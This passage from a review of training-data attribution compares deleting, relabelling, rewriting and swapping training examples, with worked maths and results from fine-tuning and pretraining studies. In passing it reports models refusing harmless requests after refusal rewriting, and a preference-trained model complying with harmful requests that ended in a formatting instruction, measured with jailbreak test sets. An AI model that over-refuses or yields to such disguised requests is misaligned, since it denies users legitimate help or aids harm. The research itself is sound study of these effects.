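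Of those 50 parts, one comes from losing the old label and 49 come from adding the new one. The flip effect is therefore mostly a prediction of what a wrong label would do, and its larger size doesn't make it better evidence about what the correct label did. The old label's contribution is also hard to recover from the flip effect, because even a measurement accurate to within 5 per cent could be off by 2.5 parts, more than twice that contribution.

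The two estimates can also rank examples differently. Suppose two examples both have label 1, one with p = 0.98 and v · x = 10, the other with p = 0.5 and v · x = 1. Leaving out the sign and the factor 1/n, the deletion estimates are 0.2 and 0.5, and the flip estimates are 10 and 1. A developer should use the flip estimates to find which labels would do the most damage if they were wrong, and the deletion estimates to choose which examples the model could do without.

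Both estimates can be badly wrong for an example the model has memorised. Suppose one parameter θ belongs to a word that occurs only in z. Training on z pushes θ up, a small penalty pulls it towards zero, and the two balance at θ = 3.89, where p = 0.98. Without z, the penalty would bring θ to zero, and with z's label flipped, θ would settle at −3.89.

| Intervention | Estimated change in θ | Actual change in θ |
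|---|---|---|
| Deletion | −0.81 | −3.89 |
| Label flip | −40.4 | −7.78 |

The formula predicts that the model would still give the old label a probability of 0.96 after deletion, but the true probability is 0.5. It underestimates the effect of deletion on θ by a factor of nearly five and overestimates the effect of the flip by a factor of about five. The estimated effects therefore differ by a factor of 50, while the actual effects differ by a factor of two. These errors arise because the formula uses the gradient and curvature of the finished model, where p is 0.98 because of z itself, and both change greatly as θ falls. If thousands of other examples shared the word, θ would barely move, so the estimates would be close and the factor of 50 would be roughly right.

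Language models have the same problem at the level of single tokens. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, show that the gradient of the usual loss, −log p, equals (1 − p) times the gradient of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)]. A token that the model predicts with near certainty therefore gets a score near zero, even if it states the fact under investigation. They propose computing scores from the negative log-odds, which removes the factor of 1 − p.

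Yu and colleagues present the use of negative log-odds as a choice of loss, but it also changes the intervention. Suppose an experimenter replaces the correct token with another, drawn in proportion to the probabilities the model gives the alternatives. The average change in the gradient of the usual loss is then exactly the gradient of the negative log-odds with its sign reversed. (This ignores the changed token's effect on later tokens.) With only two possible tokens, the replacement is a label flip. A score based on log-odds thus estimates the effect of changing what the document says, while the usual score estimates the effect of removing the document. The same caution about the new label applies, including when a developer uses such scores to choose responses to rewrite.

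### Different questions and wrong answers

To separate approximation error from differences in the question being asked, Li and colleagues used their model of clothing pictures, trained on 20,000 FashionMNIST pictures until the gradient was almost zero. For each of 1,000 test pictures, they ranked 1,000 training pictures by the exact effect of removing each one and of giving it various amounts of extra weight.

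They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair of examples is in the same order, 0 if half the pairs are, and −1 if every pair is reversed.

| Extra weight compared with removal | Kendall's τ | Overlap among the top 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.980 | 0.941 |
| 0.0001 | 0.964 | 0.899 |
| 0.001 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| 0.01 | 0.842 | 0.683 |
| 0.1 | 0.771 | 0.593 |

How much these differences matter in practice depends on the size of the weights. If the training loss is the usual average, each picture has a weight of 0.00005, so an extra weight of 0.1 is like adding 2,000 copies. Doubling a picture's weight falls between the first two rows, where about 98 or 99 per cent of pairs stay in the same order. So in this model, removing a picture and adding a second copy give almost the same ranking. Larger changes give clearly different rankings, particularly at the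 top of the list, which is the part developers usually act on.

Other choices mattered more. With a single training step, replacing the loss on the test picture with the model's raw score for the correct class lowered τ to 0.408. τ was only 0.043 between the single step and the influence function. The unrolling formula suggests this is because one step treats all directions alike, while the influence function gives far more weight to flat ones.

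To measure approximation error, Li and colleagues kept the intervention fixed and compared the influence function's estimate with the exact result for the same extra weight. Agreement again fell as the weight grew, but this time the approximation was the cause. Anyone who compares a deletion estimate directly with the results of a swap can't tell whether a poor match comes from approximation error or from the difference between deleting and swapping.

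Li and colleagues also tried a small neural network on colour photographs, where the rankings under removal and extra weight were unrelated (τ = −0.052 and 0.060). They treat this as the same pattern in a harder setting, but it is weaker evidence. After they adjusted the signs so that the two interventions should agree, only 5 to 11 per cent of the effects had matching signs, far below the half expected by chance. This would happen if the network hadn't quite finished training and further training moved the loss in the same direction whichever picture they changed. If so, we can learn little about removal and extra weight from this result.

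### Checking an estimator

The most direct way to check an estimator is to retrain with the change whose effect it predicts. For a deletion estimate, this means removing the example, and for a swap estimate, it means putting the same z′ in its place. The tested examples should include some drawn at random, because testing only those the estimator ranks highest can't reveal important examples it missed. Koh and Liang's comparisons have this limitation, since they retrained only for the examples with the largest predicted effects.

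Continuing to train the finished model takes much less compute than retraining from scratch. Koh and Liang did this on a neural network with 2,616 parameters, which they had trained for 500,000 steps. They removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn, trained for another 30,000 steps, and found a correlation of 0.86 between the predicted and actual changes. None of these models was retrained from scratch, so the result doesn't show that the predictions match leave-one-out retraining, though people sometimes cite it that way.

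A single continuation mixes the effect of the intervention with the effect of extra training. Running two continuations from the same finished model isolates the effect of the intervention. For a swap, both runs use the same batches, except that one includes z and the other z′. Paired runs are a sound test for estimators that start from the finished model, but they may understate an example's effect on the original run, because the finished model has already learned from z and may not forget it in a short continuation.

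A third approach is to plant facts whose sources are known. Yu and colleagues built the Controlled Attribution Benchmark by fine-tuning Qwen3.5-4B, an open language model, on invented facts. In one task, each fact is a made-up function that always returns the same made-up token. Between 1 and 50 documents teach each function, and the test question uses wording that none of those documents contains. An attribution method then ranks all the documents. If N documents teach a fact, the method's score is the fraction of those N that it ranks in the top N.

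With 50 functions and one document each, TRAK found about 90 per cent of the sources, and EK-FAC, a large-scale version of the influence function, found 70 per cent. With 50 documents per function, TRAK found fewer than 10 per cent and EK-FAC 45 per cent. Adding documents that copied the form of the question but described other functions reduced TRAK's score to nearly zero. BM25, a search method that matches words, did well throughout because each function has a distinctive name.

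Yu and colleagues found that most tokens in a document add only noise to its score, so they switched to log-odds and averaged only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. Together, the two changes raised the share of sources found by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. For the simplest method, a plain product of gradients, the score rose from 0.01 to 1.00 in one setting with 50 documents per function.

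A document can be the source of a fact even if deleting it would have little effect. When 50 documents teach the same function, the model may still learn it if any one of them is removed. An accurate estimator of the leave-one-out effect should then give all 50 a score near zero, which the benchmark would count as a failure. The fall in scores may also be due to each document being repeated less often. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps roughly constant, so the model saw each document about 200 times when there was one per function but only four times when there were 50.

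They also tested the change to log-odds by deleting documents, using an existing benchmark of real facts. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained with eight seeds and measured how far the model's accuracy on those facts fell. When they removed the most documents, switching to log-odds increased the fall from 8 to 40 per cent for TRAK, and making both changes increased it from 30 to 46 per cent for EK-FAC. This is stronger evidence than the test with planted facts that the new scores find documents the model depends on, though it concerns groups of documents and not single ones. A score resembling a swap estimate also worked better for choosing which documents to delete, perhaps because documents that the model has learned well no longer drop out of the ranking.

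An experimenter could also use the invented functions to test swap estimates directly. The benchmark's software inserts the answer tokens after a language model has written the documents, so the experimenter could change the answer in one document, or in all 50, without changing any other word. Retraining on the edited documents would give the true swap effect, and retraining without those documents at all would give the deletion effect for the same facts.

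## Relabelling, rewriting and label swapping compared with deletion in fine-tuning

Few researchers have retrained a model both with certain training examples deleted and with the same examples replaced, then compared the results. Those who did mostly changed groups of examples, in one case 30,000 at a time, because changing one example in a large dataset usually has too small an effect to detect.

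A group's effect puts only a weak limit on the effects of its members. If an experimenter swaps k examples one after another and retrains after each swap, the k changes in the behaviour measure add up to the group effect, so at least one must be as large as the group effect divided by k. If swapping 1,600 responses lowers a refusal rate by 46 points, at least one swap lowers it by about 0.029 points or more. But that swap may come after many others, and each swap made alone in the original data could still have no effect. The group result also doesn't show which members mattered. It can show whether a method of choosing examples works better than chance, and whether replacing the chosen examples does more than deleting them.

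### Relabelling in simple classifiers

Early comparisons used classifiers, where the replacement can be the same example with another label. Kong, Shen and Huang (2022), in *Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling*, use an influence function to find the training examples that raise a classifier's loss on a small validation set, then change those examples' labels and retrain. For a yes-or-no label, the predicted effect of flipping the label is 1/(1 − p) times that of deleting the example, where p is the model's probability for the existing label. Since this factor is always above 1, they conclude that relabelling harmful examples lowers the test loss more than deleting them.

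That proof relies on linear estimates and assumes that each example acts independently. Linear estimates don't account for overshooting. If an example pushes the model slightly too far one way, deleting it may be enough, and flipping its label may push the model too far the other way. The proof also doesn't require the old label to be wrong. Even a correctly labelled example gets a new label if it raises the validation loss. With more than two classes, the new label only steers the model away from the old class, because Kong and colleagues aim to improve the model, not to recover the true label. In their tests on ten real-world datasets, their method beat existing ways of dropping or down-weighting harmful examples. These results are evidence that relabelling is useful, but they don't show that the old labels were mistakes.

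In *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023) looked for the smallest set of training examples whose deletion would reverse a particular prediction. They estimated how far each deletion would move the prediction, added examples to the set, starting with the largest estimated effects, until the prediction should flip, and then retrained without them to check. Their models were logistic regressions that sorted short texts into two classes. One model misclassified a favourable film review as negative, and deleting a single training example, a hostile review that also mentioned sex and drugs, would have corrected the error. Most predictions needed far more deletions, and the average set had between 134 and 569 examples, depending on the dataset and on how the model represented the text. Yang, Jain and Wallace add that several different sets may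 each reverse the same prediction, so an example outside the set they found may still matter.

Yang, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, looked for the smallest set of training examples that would flip a prediction when relabelled, and compared it with the smallest set that would do so when removed from the same data. They repeated the comparison after flipping 30 per cent of the training labels, but only for test items that the model got wrong. The table gives the average set sizes. In the last two columns, each figure is the sum of the averages they published separately for examples with flipped labels and correctly labelled examples.

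| Dataset | Delete, clean labels | Relabel, clean labels | Delete, 30% wrong labels | Relabel, 30% wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 440.4 | 67.0 | 72.6 | 34.5 |
| Film reviews | 636.8 | 138.5 | 3.9 | 2.1 |
| Hate speech | 411.6 | 49.3 | 125.2 | 64.0 |

Deletion needs about five to eight times as many examples as relabelling on clean data, but only about twice as many when many labels are wrong. The factor 1/(1 − p) may explain this difference. A model trained on clean labels is often confident, so p is high and each flip has the same effect as several deletions. A model trained on many wrong labels is less confident, and at p = 0.5 a flip has the same effect as exactly two deletions. The different choice of test items may also have contributed.

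Yang, Xu and Yu argue that a smaller set saves work for someone inspecting suspicious data, but their loan figures give this little support. Only 34 per cent of the loan examples chosen for relabelling were planted errors, hardly more than the 30 per cent in the data as a whole, compared with 63 per cent of those chosen for deletion. For hate speech, the shares were 87 per cent for relabelling and 83 per cent for deletion. A smaller set may contain the examples whose labels would have the most effect if changed, whether or not those labels are wrong.

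The set sizes are also estimates, and retraining didn't always confirm them. For film reviews represented by word counts, the deletion method found a set for 78 per cent of the test reviews, and retraining reversed the model's prediction for almost all of those. The relabelling method found a set for every review, but retraining reversed only 72 per cent of the predictions. For student essays, deletion found sets for 12 per cent and reversed 11 per cent, while relabelling found sets for 77 per cent and reversed 40 per cent. So some of the relabelling sets were too small to reverse the prediction. The deletion method had an advantage because it updated its estimates several times, while the relabelling method calculated them once.

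### Rewriting responses in supervised fine-tuning

*From Reweighting to Rewriting*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, gives the most direct comparison of deleting and rewriting responses. They changed 1,600 examples, or 2.5 per cent of the fine-tuning data, and trained four open language models with between one and seven billion parameters, keeping the data in the same order for every model. They measured behaviour mainly by abstention recall, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines to answer.

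To choose the examples, Luo and colleagues took 300 other questions, each paired with a response that declined to answer, and used an influence function to predict how each training example affected the model's probability of giving those responses. They call the 1,600 examples with the highest scores "helpful" and the 1,600 with the lowest "harmful". These labels describe only the predicted effect on abstention. A "harmful" example might be a confident answer to a confused question about music.

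They then applied four interventions to each group and to random groups of the same size:

- deletion;
- doubled weight;
- aligned rewriting, which replaces the response with a refusal to answer;
- opposed rewriting, which replaces it with a statement of willingness to help.

The paper describes deletion both as giving the examples zero weight and as removing them from the data. Removal would have shortened a run of 500 updates by about 12, so the difference between the two is probably small here.

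Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Deleting "helpful" examples should have made the models abstain less, but it sometimes made them abstain more. Trying other weights, or changing 800 or 3,200 examples instead of 1,600, didn't produce a consistent pattern. Rewriting examples had larger effects in the intended direction, and these generally grew with the number of rewritten examples. The table shows abstention recall after aligned rewriting, in per cent.

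| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | "Helpful" examples rewritten | "Harmful" examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4 | 38.5 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5 | 47.6 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0 | 47.5 | 62.8 | 49.3 |
| OLMo2-7B | 46.9 | 50.2 | 59.7 | 63.3 |

The selection advantage, which is the difference between a chosen group and the random group, ranges from 2 to 16 points. Placing the refusals in random examples added between 0 and 5.5 points. In seven of the eight comparisons, the choice of examples contributed more than the presence of 1,600 refusals.

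The deletion results suggest that the chosen examples did not cause the models' original habits. In the earlier notation, rewriting z changes the behaviour measure by A(z′) − A(z), where A(z) is the effect of adding the original example to the rest of the data and A(z′) is the effect of adding the rewritten one. Deleting the chosen examples did little, so A(z) was small, at least for the group as a whole, and most of the gain from rewriting must have come from A(z′). The influence scores seem to have identified prompts for which a new response would have a large effect, which would also explain why aligned rewriting worked at both ends of the ranking. In a test on the smallest model, Luo and colleagues ranked examples by the absolute value of the influence score, and aligned rewriting worked about as well as it did with their usual ranking.

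Rewriting also has less effect when the original response is already close to the rewrite. Luo and colleagues also chose examples by how strongly the model's internal activity registered the prompt as unanswerable. Opposed rewriting of these examples had a large effect, but aligned rewriting added little. They suggest that many of the original responses already declined to answer, so another refusal taught the model nothing new, as in the knife case.

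The influence formula for a swap predicted the direction of the change. When Luo and colleagues replaced the gradient of each original response with that of the aligned one, the scores rose in every group, and many "harmful" examples became helpful. But they chose the examples by the ordinary score and used the swap estimate to explain their results. Ranking examples by the swap estimate would be a natural next test, since it predicts the effect of the intervention they carried out.

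The models trained on rewritten examples also declined some questions that they could have answered. For OLMo2-7B, precision (the share of its abstentions that were justified) fell from 77 per cent to 73 per cent after rewriting random examples, 71 per cent after rewriting "helpful" ones and 68 per cent after rewriting "harmful" ones. On questions with missing context, a kind of unanswerable question that played little part in the selection, rewriting chosen examples had no consistent advantage over rewriting random ones, so the models weren't simply refusing everything.

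### Working out the selection advantage for safety

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo2-7B with refusals of harmful requests. One of their tests, WJB-Harmful, uses harmful requests disguised to get past a model's refusals. Higher scores are safer, and the model trained on the original data scored 0.792. The table shows the score after each intervention, with the change from 0.792 in brackets.

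| Intervention | Random examples | "Helpful" examples | Selection advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned rewriting | 0.795 (+0.003) | 0.880 (+0.088) | +0.085 |
| Opposed rewriting | 0.346 (−0.446) | 0.334 (−0.458) | −0.012 |
| Deletion | 0.763 (−0.029) | 0.784 (−0.008) | +0.021 |
| Doubled weight | 0.793 (+0.001) | 0.779 (−0.013) | −0.014 |

For aligned rewriting, the advantage is 0.088 − 0.003 = 0.085, so nearly all of the gain depends on which examples received the refusals. Opposed rewriting has a much larger effect, but 97 per cent of it also appears when random examples receive the new responses, so on this test almost all of the effect comes from the new text rather than the choice of examples. Without the random group, an experimenter would probably have taken the fall of 0.458 as strong evidence that the attribution method works.

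Because the study includes deletion of the same "helpful" examples, each rewriting effect can also be split into the effect of losing the old responses and the effect of adding the new ones:

- aligned rewriting: +0.088 = −0.008 + 0.096;
- opposed rewriting: −0.458 = −0.008 − 0.450.

In both cases, losing the old responses contributed almost nothing. The −0.008 may well be noise. The published scores have no error bars, but deleting 1,600 random examples lowered the score by 0.029 even though 97.5 per cent of the data remained, which suggests that differences of a few hundredths can arise by chance. An advantage of 0.085 is well above that level, but the advantages for deletion and doubled weight are not.

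The selection advantage for opposed rewriting is nearly absent on some tests but not on others. The next table shows results for the same models on four more sets of harmful requests.

| Test | Score without changes | Selection advantage, aligned | Opposed effect, random examples | Opposed effect, "helpful" examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WJB-Harmful | 0.792 | +0.085 | −0.446 | −0.458 |
| Do Anything Now | 0.693 | +0.077 | −0.173 | −0.126 |
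| TrustLLM | 0.763 | +0.045 | −0.190 | −0.318 |
| WildGuard | 0.937 | +0.035 | −0.260 | −0.423 |
| HarmBench | 0.841 | +0.015 | −0.210 | −0.425 |

On HarmBench, rewriting selected examples did twice as much damage as rewriting random ones. Averaged over the five tests, rewriting random examples produced about 73 per cent of the opposed effect, so the new text accounted for most of it, but selection also mattered. The aligned advantage was positive on all five tests. These results are not fully independent, because they come from the same few trained models.

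The scores also run only from 0 to 1, which makes large and small effects hard to compare. A model that starts at 0.792 can gain at most 0.208 but lose 0.792. Aligned rewriting of "helpful" examples raised the score by 0.088, or 42 per cent of the possible gain, and opposed rewriting lowered it by 0.458, or 58 per cent of the possible loss. The two effects are much closer in size as percentages of the possible change than as raw differences.

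The replacement texts also differ in variety. Luo and colleagues drew the refusals from 100 templates but the opposed responses from only 20, so each opposed template appeared about 80 times. One of them, "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request," agrees to answer but contains no answer. The model may have learned to open with agreement, which would explain why the placement of the templates hardly mattered. Real answers to the same prompts might have had a different effect.

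Aligned rewriting of "helpful" examples also lowered the score on XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 0.516 to 0.252. Using the same refusals with random examples gave a score of 0.504, so the drop, like the benefit, depended on which examples were selected. Luo and colleagues attribute the drop to excessive refusal, but two of their other results don't fit that explanation well. The score also fell to 0.252 after opposed rewriting, which made the model refuse less. And on harmless requests written in the style of WildJailbreak, where a higher score is supposed to be better, aligned rewriting raised the score from 0.644 to 0.764. Some loss on harmless requests is likely, but its size can't be determined from these results.

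### Swapping the responses in preference pairs

An experimenter can swap the accepted and rejected responses in a preference pair without writing any new text. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) compared this swap with deletion on OLMo 2 7B, which was trained with supervised fine-tuning and then direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, on 378,341 pairs. Before DPO, the model refused harmful requests whether or not they ended with a harmless formatting instruction such as "no more than 50 words". After DPO, it complied with 7.63 per cent of the harmful requests that ended with such an instruction, although nobody had planted this behaviour.

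To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri recorded the model's internal activity as it read a harmful response and a refusal to the same prompt. They averaged the difference between the two over 150 prompts to get a direction that represents the behaviour. For each training pair, they calculated the same difference between the accepted and rejected responses, then ranked the pairs by how closely this difference matched the direction. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted response complied with a questionable request and the rejected one refused. An automatic process had created these labels by collecting responses from a pool of 20 language models, accepting the one that GPT-4o scored highest, and picking the rejected one at random from the rest.

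The table gives the percentage of harmful responses after they changed the top-ranked pairs, or random pairs, and repeated the preference training.

| Pairs changed | Top-ranked, deleted | Random, deleted | Top-ranked, swapped | Random, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 5.13 | 6.78 | 6.38 | 7.68 |
| 12,000 | 3.30 | 8.18 | 6.33 | 5.16 |
| 30,000 | 2.86 | 6.67 | 1.66 | 4.96 |

At 30,000 pairs, deletion reduced the harmful rate by 63 per cent and swapping reduced it by 78 per cent. *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, a web version of the paper from Aranguri's employer, Goodfire, interprets the second figure as a sign of systematic labelling mistakes. This inference is doubtful because swapping 30,000 random pairs, most of which presumably had sensible labels, also reduced the rate, by 35 per cent. Reading the top-ranked pairs gives better evidence of mistakes, though even there the right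 label can be a matter of opinion. In one of the five highest-ranked pairs, for example, the response labelled as better is a poem mocking a public figure's looks, and the other is a refusal.

The order of the interventions reverses when they are compared by selection advantage, which is 2.86 − 6.67 = −3.81 points for deletion and 1.66 − 4.96 = −3.30 for swapping. Swapping had the larger total effect, but more of it also appeared with random pairs. The half-point gap is too small to rank the two confidently. The published intervals account only for variation from the choice of test prompts, and the three random deletions gave rates from 6.67 to 8.18, so retraining seems to add at least a point of variation.

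One possible reason random swaps help is that they weaken preference training overall, which produced the behaviour. Thirty thousand pairs are about 8 per cent of the data, so deleting them leaves about 92 per cent of the original training signal. Swapping them cancels a further 8 per cent, leaving about 84 per cent. Scores on two other tests moved back towards their level before DPO, as this explanation predicts, but scores on an instruction-following test did not.

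The result also depends on how many pairs are swapped or deleted. Xiao and Aranguri tried five ways of ranking the pairs, including an adapted gradient method and a language model that judged toxicity. With 3,000 pairs, deletion gave a lower harmful rate than swapping under all five. With 12,000 it did so under four, and with 30,000 under one. A pattern this regular is unlikely to be noise from single runs. Xiao and Aranguri suggest that there must be enough corrected pairs to outweigh the remaining bad ones. This doesn't fully explain the result, because deletion leaves the same bad pairs in the data and adds no corrected ones, yet it worked better with fewer pairs.

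### Why a swap is a larger dose than a deletion

Changing the same number of pairs doesn't make two interventions equally strong. For a prompt x with accepted response a and rejected response r, DPO calculates the margin

m = β[log(π(a|x)/π₀(a|x)) − log(π(r|x)/π₀(r|x))],

where π is the model in training, π₀ is the model at the start of DPO, and β is a constant. The margin is positive if training has made a more likely relative to r. The loss is −log s(m), where s(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) lies between 0 and 1.

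This is the yes-or-no classifier's loss with s(m) in place of p, so the earlier calculation for a flipped label applies. Zero weighting removes the example's gradient, −(1 − s(m))∇m, where ∇m is the gradient of the margin. Swapping the responses reverses the sign of m and replaces that gradient with s(m)∇m, a total change of ∇m. At the start of training, π and π₀ are the same model, so m = 0 and s(m) = 0.5, and zero weighting changes the gradient half as much as swapping does.

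At the start of training, a swap therefore changes the gradient by exactly twice as much as zero weighting does, whatever the responses contain. Deleting the pair has nearly the same effect as zero weighting if the batches are large and otherwise unchanged. Later in training, the ratio between the two changes, measured at the same parameters, is 1 + e^m, where m is the model's margin on the pair. At a margin of 2, the ratio is about 8.4.

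Swapping 30,000 pairs is thus initially as large an intervention as deleting 60,000 similar ones, so the reductions of 78 and 63 per cent come from interventions of unequal size. A fairer test would compare deleting all 30,000 top-ranked pairs with swapping a random half of them and leaving the other half unchanged. Both interventions would initially change the total gradient by about the same amount, and the pairs would be equally well chosen. The published runs include no comparison this close, but nothing in them suggests that swapping works better than deletion for an intervention of the same size. Swapping the top 12,000 pairs, initially equivalent to deleting 24,000, left a harmful rate of 6.33 per cent, whereas deleting 30,000 left 2.86 per cent.

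Doubling the dose can't double a reduction of 63 per cent, because the harmful rate can't fall below zero. Deletion left a harmful rate of 2.86 per cent, and swapping instead of deleting lowered it by another 1.20 points. One way to allow for this limit is to compare log-odds, the logarithm of the harmful rate divided by the harmless rate, which have no lower limit. Deletion lowers the log-odds by 1.03 and swapping by 1.59, a ratio of about 1.5, compared with 1.25 in percentage points. The log-odds figures are rough, because each rate is an average over 120 prompts, and the model's behaviour may vary widely between them.

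Side effects should also be compared with those of swapping random pairs. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the original DPO model scored 72.5 per cent. The score was 72.9 after deleting the 30,000 top-ranked pairs, 68.2 after swapping them, and 68.5 after swapping random pairs. The loss therefore apparently came from reversing that many preferences and depended little on which pairs Xiao and Aranguri chose. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the loss is probably real but its exact size is uncertain. The model had scored 53.8 before DPO, so swapping removed roughly a fifth of the gain from preference training.

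Deleting more data can avoid that drawback and reduce the behaviour further than swapping does. Xiao and Aranguri also removed every pair containing a response from any of the four source models that one of their rankings had flagged most often. The harmful rate fell to 1.17 per cent, compared with 1.66 per cent after swapping, and the mathematics score was 74.2. They did not report a control that removed four randomly chosen source models, so part of the reduction may have come from training on less data.

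## Removing and rewriting text in pretraining corpora

In a pretraining corpus, an example may be a document, a sentence or a single token among billions of words. An experimenter who removes a document needs other text to fill the gap, and the corpus probably still contains copies or paraphrases of it. Each test also requires another pretraining run. Even the GPT-2 runs that tested a single row of text took about ten hours each, and pretraining a large model takes far too much compute to repeat for every document. Researchers have reduced the compute by removing a whole topic at once, training small models on small corpora, or rerunning only a short stretch of a larger run.

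### What fills the gap

Developers usually decide in advance how many tokens a pretraining run will use, so they have to make up for any text they remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether filtering the corpus could keep a model from learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. They trained each 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens in an annealing phase, a final stage with more instructive and specialist text. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, and chose a training length that would let a model score about 50 per cent.

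The stronger of O'Brien and colleagues' two filters removed every document with at least two terms from a blocklist, or 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents and 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents. To still reach 550 billion tokens, the filtered models trained for slightly more than one epoch, which in effect replaced the flagged documents with repeats of other text.

The weaker filter treated the pretraining text the same way, but in the annealing phase a classifier checked each flagged document, and only 4.96 per cent were removed. O'Brien and colleagues replaced these with documents that the blocklist had flagged but the classifier had approved, which kept the share of scientific text about the same. This is close to a matched replacement, since the new documents are also scientific but do not cover the dangerous subject.

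EleutherAI reports in a blog post about its study *Deep Ignorance* that filtering lowered WMDP-Bio scores to nearly the level of guessing. It attributes the drop to filtering because the models differed only in their data. This argument is sound, but it shows the effect of the whole edit, which includes adding filler as well as removing text. The filler hardly matters for WMDP-Bio, because repeated training on ordinary web pages is unlikely to change how well a model answers questions about viruses.

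The filler could matter more for general ability. The stronger filter slightly lowered scores on MMLU, a broad exam covering 57 subjects, while the weaker one caused no notable loss. This is possibly because the stronger filter also removed harmless science from the annealing text without replacing it with other science. Nearly half of the annealing documents that the blocklist caught were acceptable by the classifier's standard. But the two filters also removed different amounts of text, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the filler.

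### "A beautiful five days"

English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they also accept "a beautiful five days", where a singular article goes with a plural noun. Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, asked whether a model could learn this construction without seeing it. They used BabyLM, a corpus of about 100 million words, roughly as many as a person might encounter while growing up. They found 2,448 instances of the construction, in about 0.02 per cent of the sentences.

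They trained small models on the full corpus, on a corpus without the 2,448 instances, and on corpora with the same words in an ungrammatical order, such as "a five beautiful days" or "five beautiful a days". Each result is an average over three seeds. A test item counted as correct only if the model scored the proper phrase above four corrupted versions of it, so guessing would give 6.25 per cent.

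Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70 per cent, and models that never saw the construction scored 47 per cent. This shows that the rest of the corpus taught the models much of what they knew about the construction, but removal alone can't show whether they would have learned any odd word order equally well from some examples.

Models trained on corrupted text, with "five beautiful a days" in place of the real construction, scored only 37 per cent on a matching test of that order. Although they had seen thousands of examples, they did worse than models tested on the real construction without having seen any examples of it. The rest of the corpus therefore helps models learn the real word order in particular.

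The same models scored about 43 per cent on the real construction. Replacing the real phrases with corrupted ones therefore lowered the score by 27 points, 23 from losing the real phrases and 4 from adding the corrupted ones. Misra and Mahowald couldn't have separated these two effects if they had only run the replacement. The 23-point drop is probably not noise, though the 4-point drop may be.

In a second experiment, Misra and Mahowald also removed phrases that might have taught the construction indirectly, and repeated other sentences to keep the number of tokens the same. Removing the phrases that look most like the target, such as "the beautiful five days", made almost no difference. Removing cases where English treats a plural measure as a single thing, such as "a few days is all we need", made the unseen construction 36.5 per cent less likely on average. As a control, they removed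 a random set of sentences as large as their largest targeted removal. These models did almost as well as those that had lost only the construction, so the loss of data alone probably doesn't explain the result. The experiment also shows that experimenters can't identify influential text by its surface similarity to the target.

The study dates from March 2024 and covers one construction in small models. Later work on chess supports the general idea but doesn't replicate the experiment. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained models on written chess games in which nobody gives check (attacks the king). At the first check of a new game, these models gave the top rank among legal replies to the move actually played in 65 to 68 per cent of games, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on ordinary games.

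### Rerunning part of a real training run

In *Rewriting History* (October 2025), Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues avoided full pretraining runs by repeating a short part of one. They used OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish the training text and many checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). They chose test questions, found documents that matched them, changed those documents, then retrained the model and measured the effect. One aim was to stop a model from learning certain facts.

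1. Choose test questions that the model first answered correctly at one checkpoint and kept answering correctly until a much later one. This reduces the number of lucky guesses.
2. Search the text that the model read just before that checkpoint for documents that may have taught it the answers.
3. Replace those documents with unrelated ones.
4. Return to the checkpoint before that text, restore the optimiser's memory, and train again on the edited text in the original order. This took 500 steps for the model with one billion parameters and 150 for the one with seven billion.
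5. Compare the result with a rerun on the original text, and repeat both. Nadkarni and colleagues used three or five repeats, because even identical reruns gave different results on their hardware.

Their first case study covered simple facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. When they replaced every document in the stretch that mentioned both "Paris" and "France", accuracy fell, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer. When they replaced every document that mentioned either name, the models didn't learn the facts. The second edit changed 17 to 44 per cent of the documents, compared with at most 5 per cent for the first, so it shows much less about which documents mattered. The models learned some facts sooner when they moved documents with both names into an earlier stretch.

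Many exam questions have no pair of names to search for. For these, Nadkarni and colleagues searched for relevant documents using BM25, which matches words, and DPR, which compares numerical summaries of meaning. They replaced 1,000 documents per question with low-relevance documents. The table shows percentage accuracy on the chosen questions.

| Model and test | Rerun on the original text | BM25 matches replaced | DPR matches replaced |
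|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MMLU | 89.8 | 76.0 | 86.0 |
| 1B, OpenBookQA | 88.7 | 70.2 | 78.0 |
| 1B, SciQ | 89.8 | 48.3 | 59.4 |
| 7B, MMLU | 84.8 | 46.8 | 57.1 |
| 7B, OpenBookQA | 78.0 | 65.3 | 70.0 |
| 7B, SciQ | 80.6 | 50.6 | 55.0 |

The first column shows how fragile newly learned answers are. Nadkarni and colleagues chose questions that the original model had answered correctly, yet reruns on the same text answered between 10 and 22 per cent of them incorrectly. Replacing a tenth of the documents with any other text might add a few more errors. Nadkarni and colleagues also checked all the other questions about simple facts, and accuracy on those hardly changed. But those questions weren't chosen for being newly learned, so the answers to them may be less fragile.

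The main experiments don't include a rerun with random documents replaced, which would have shown how much of the drop came from a general disturbance to the corpus. The DPR results offer partial evidence. Replacing DPR matches lowered the smaller model's MMLU score by only 3.8 points, so a general disturbance of that size probably explains little of the 13.8 points lost with BM25.

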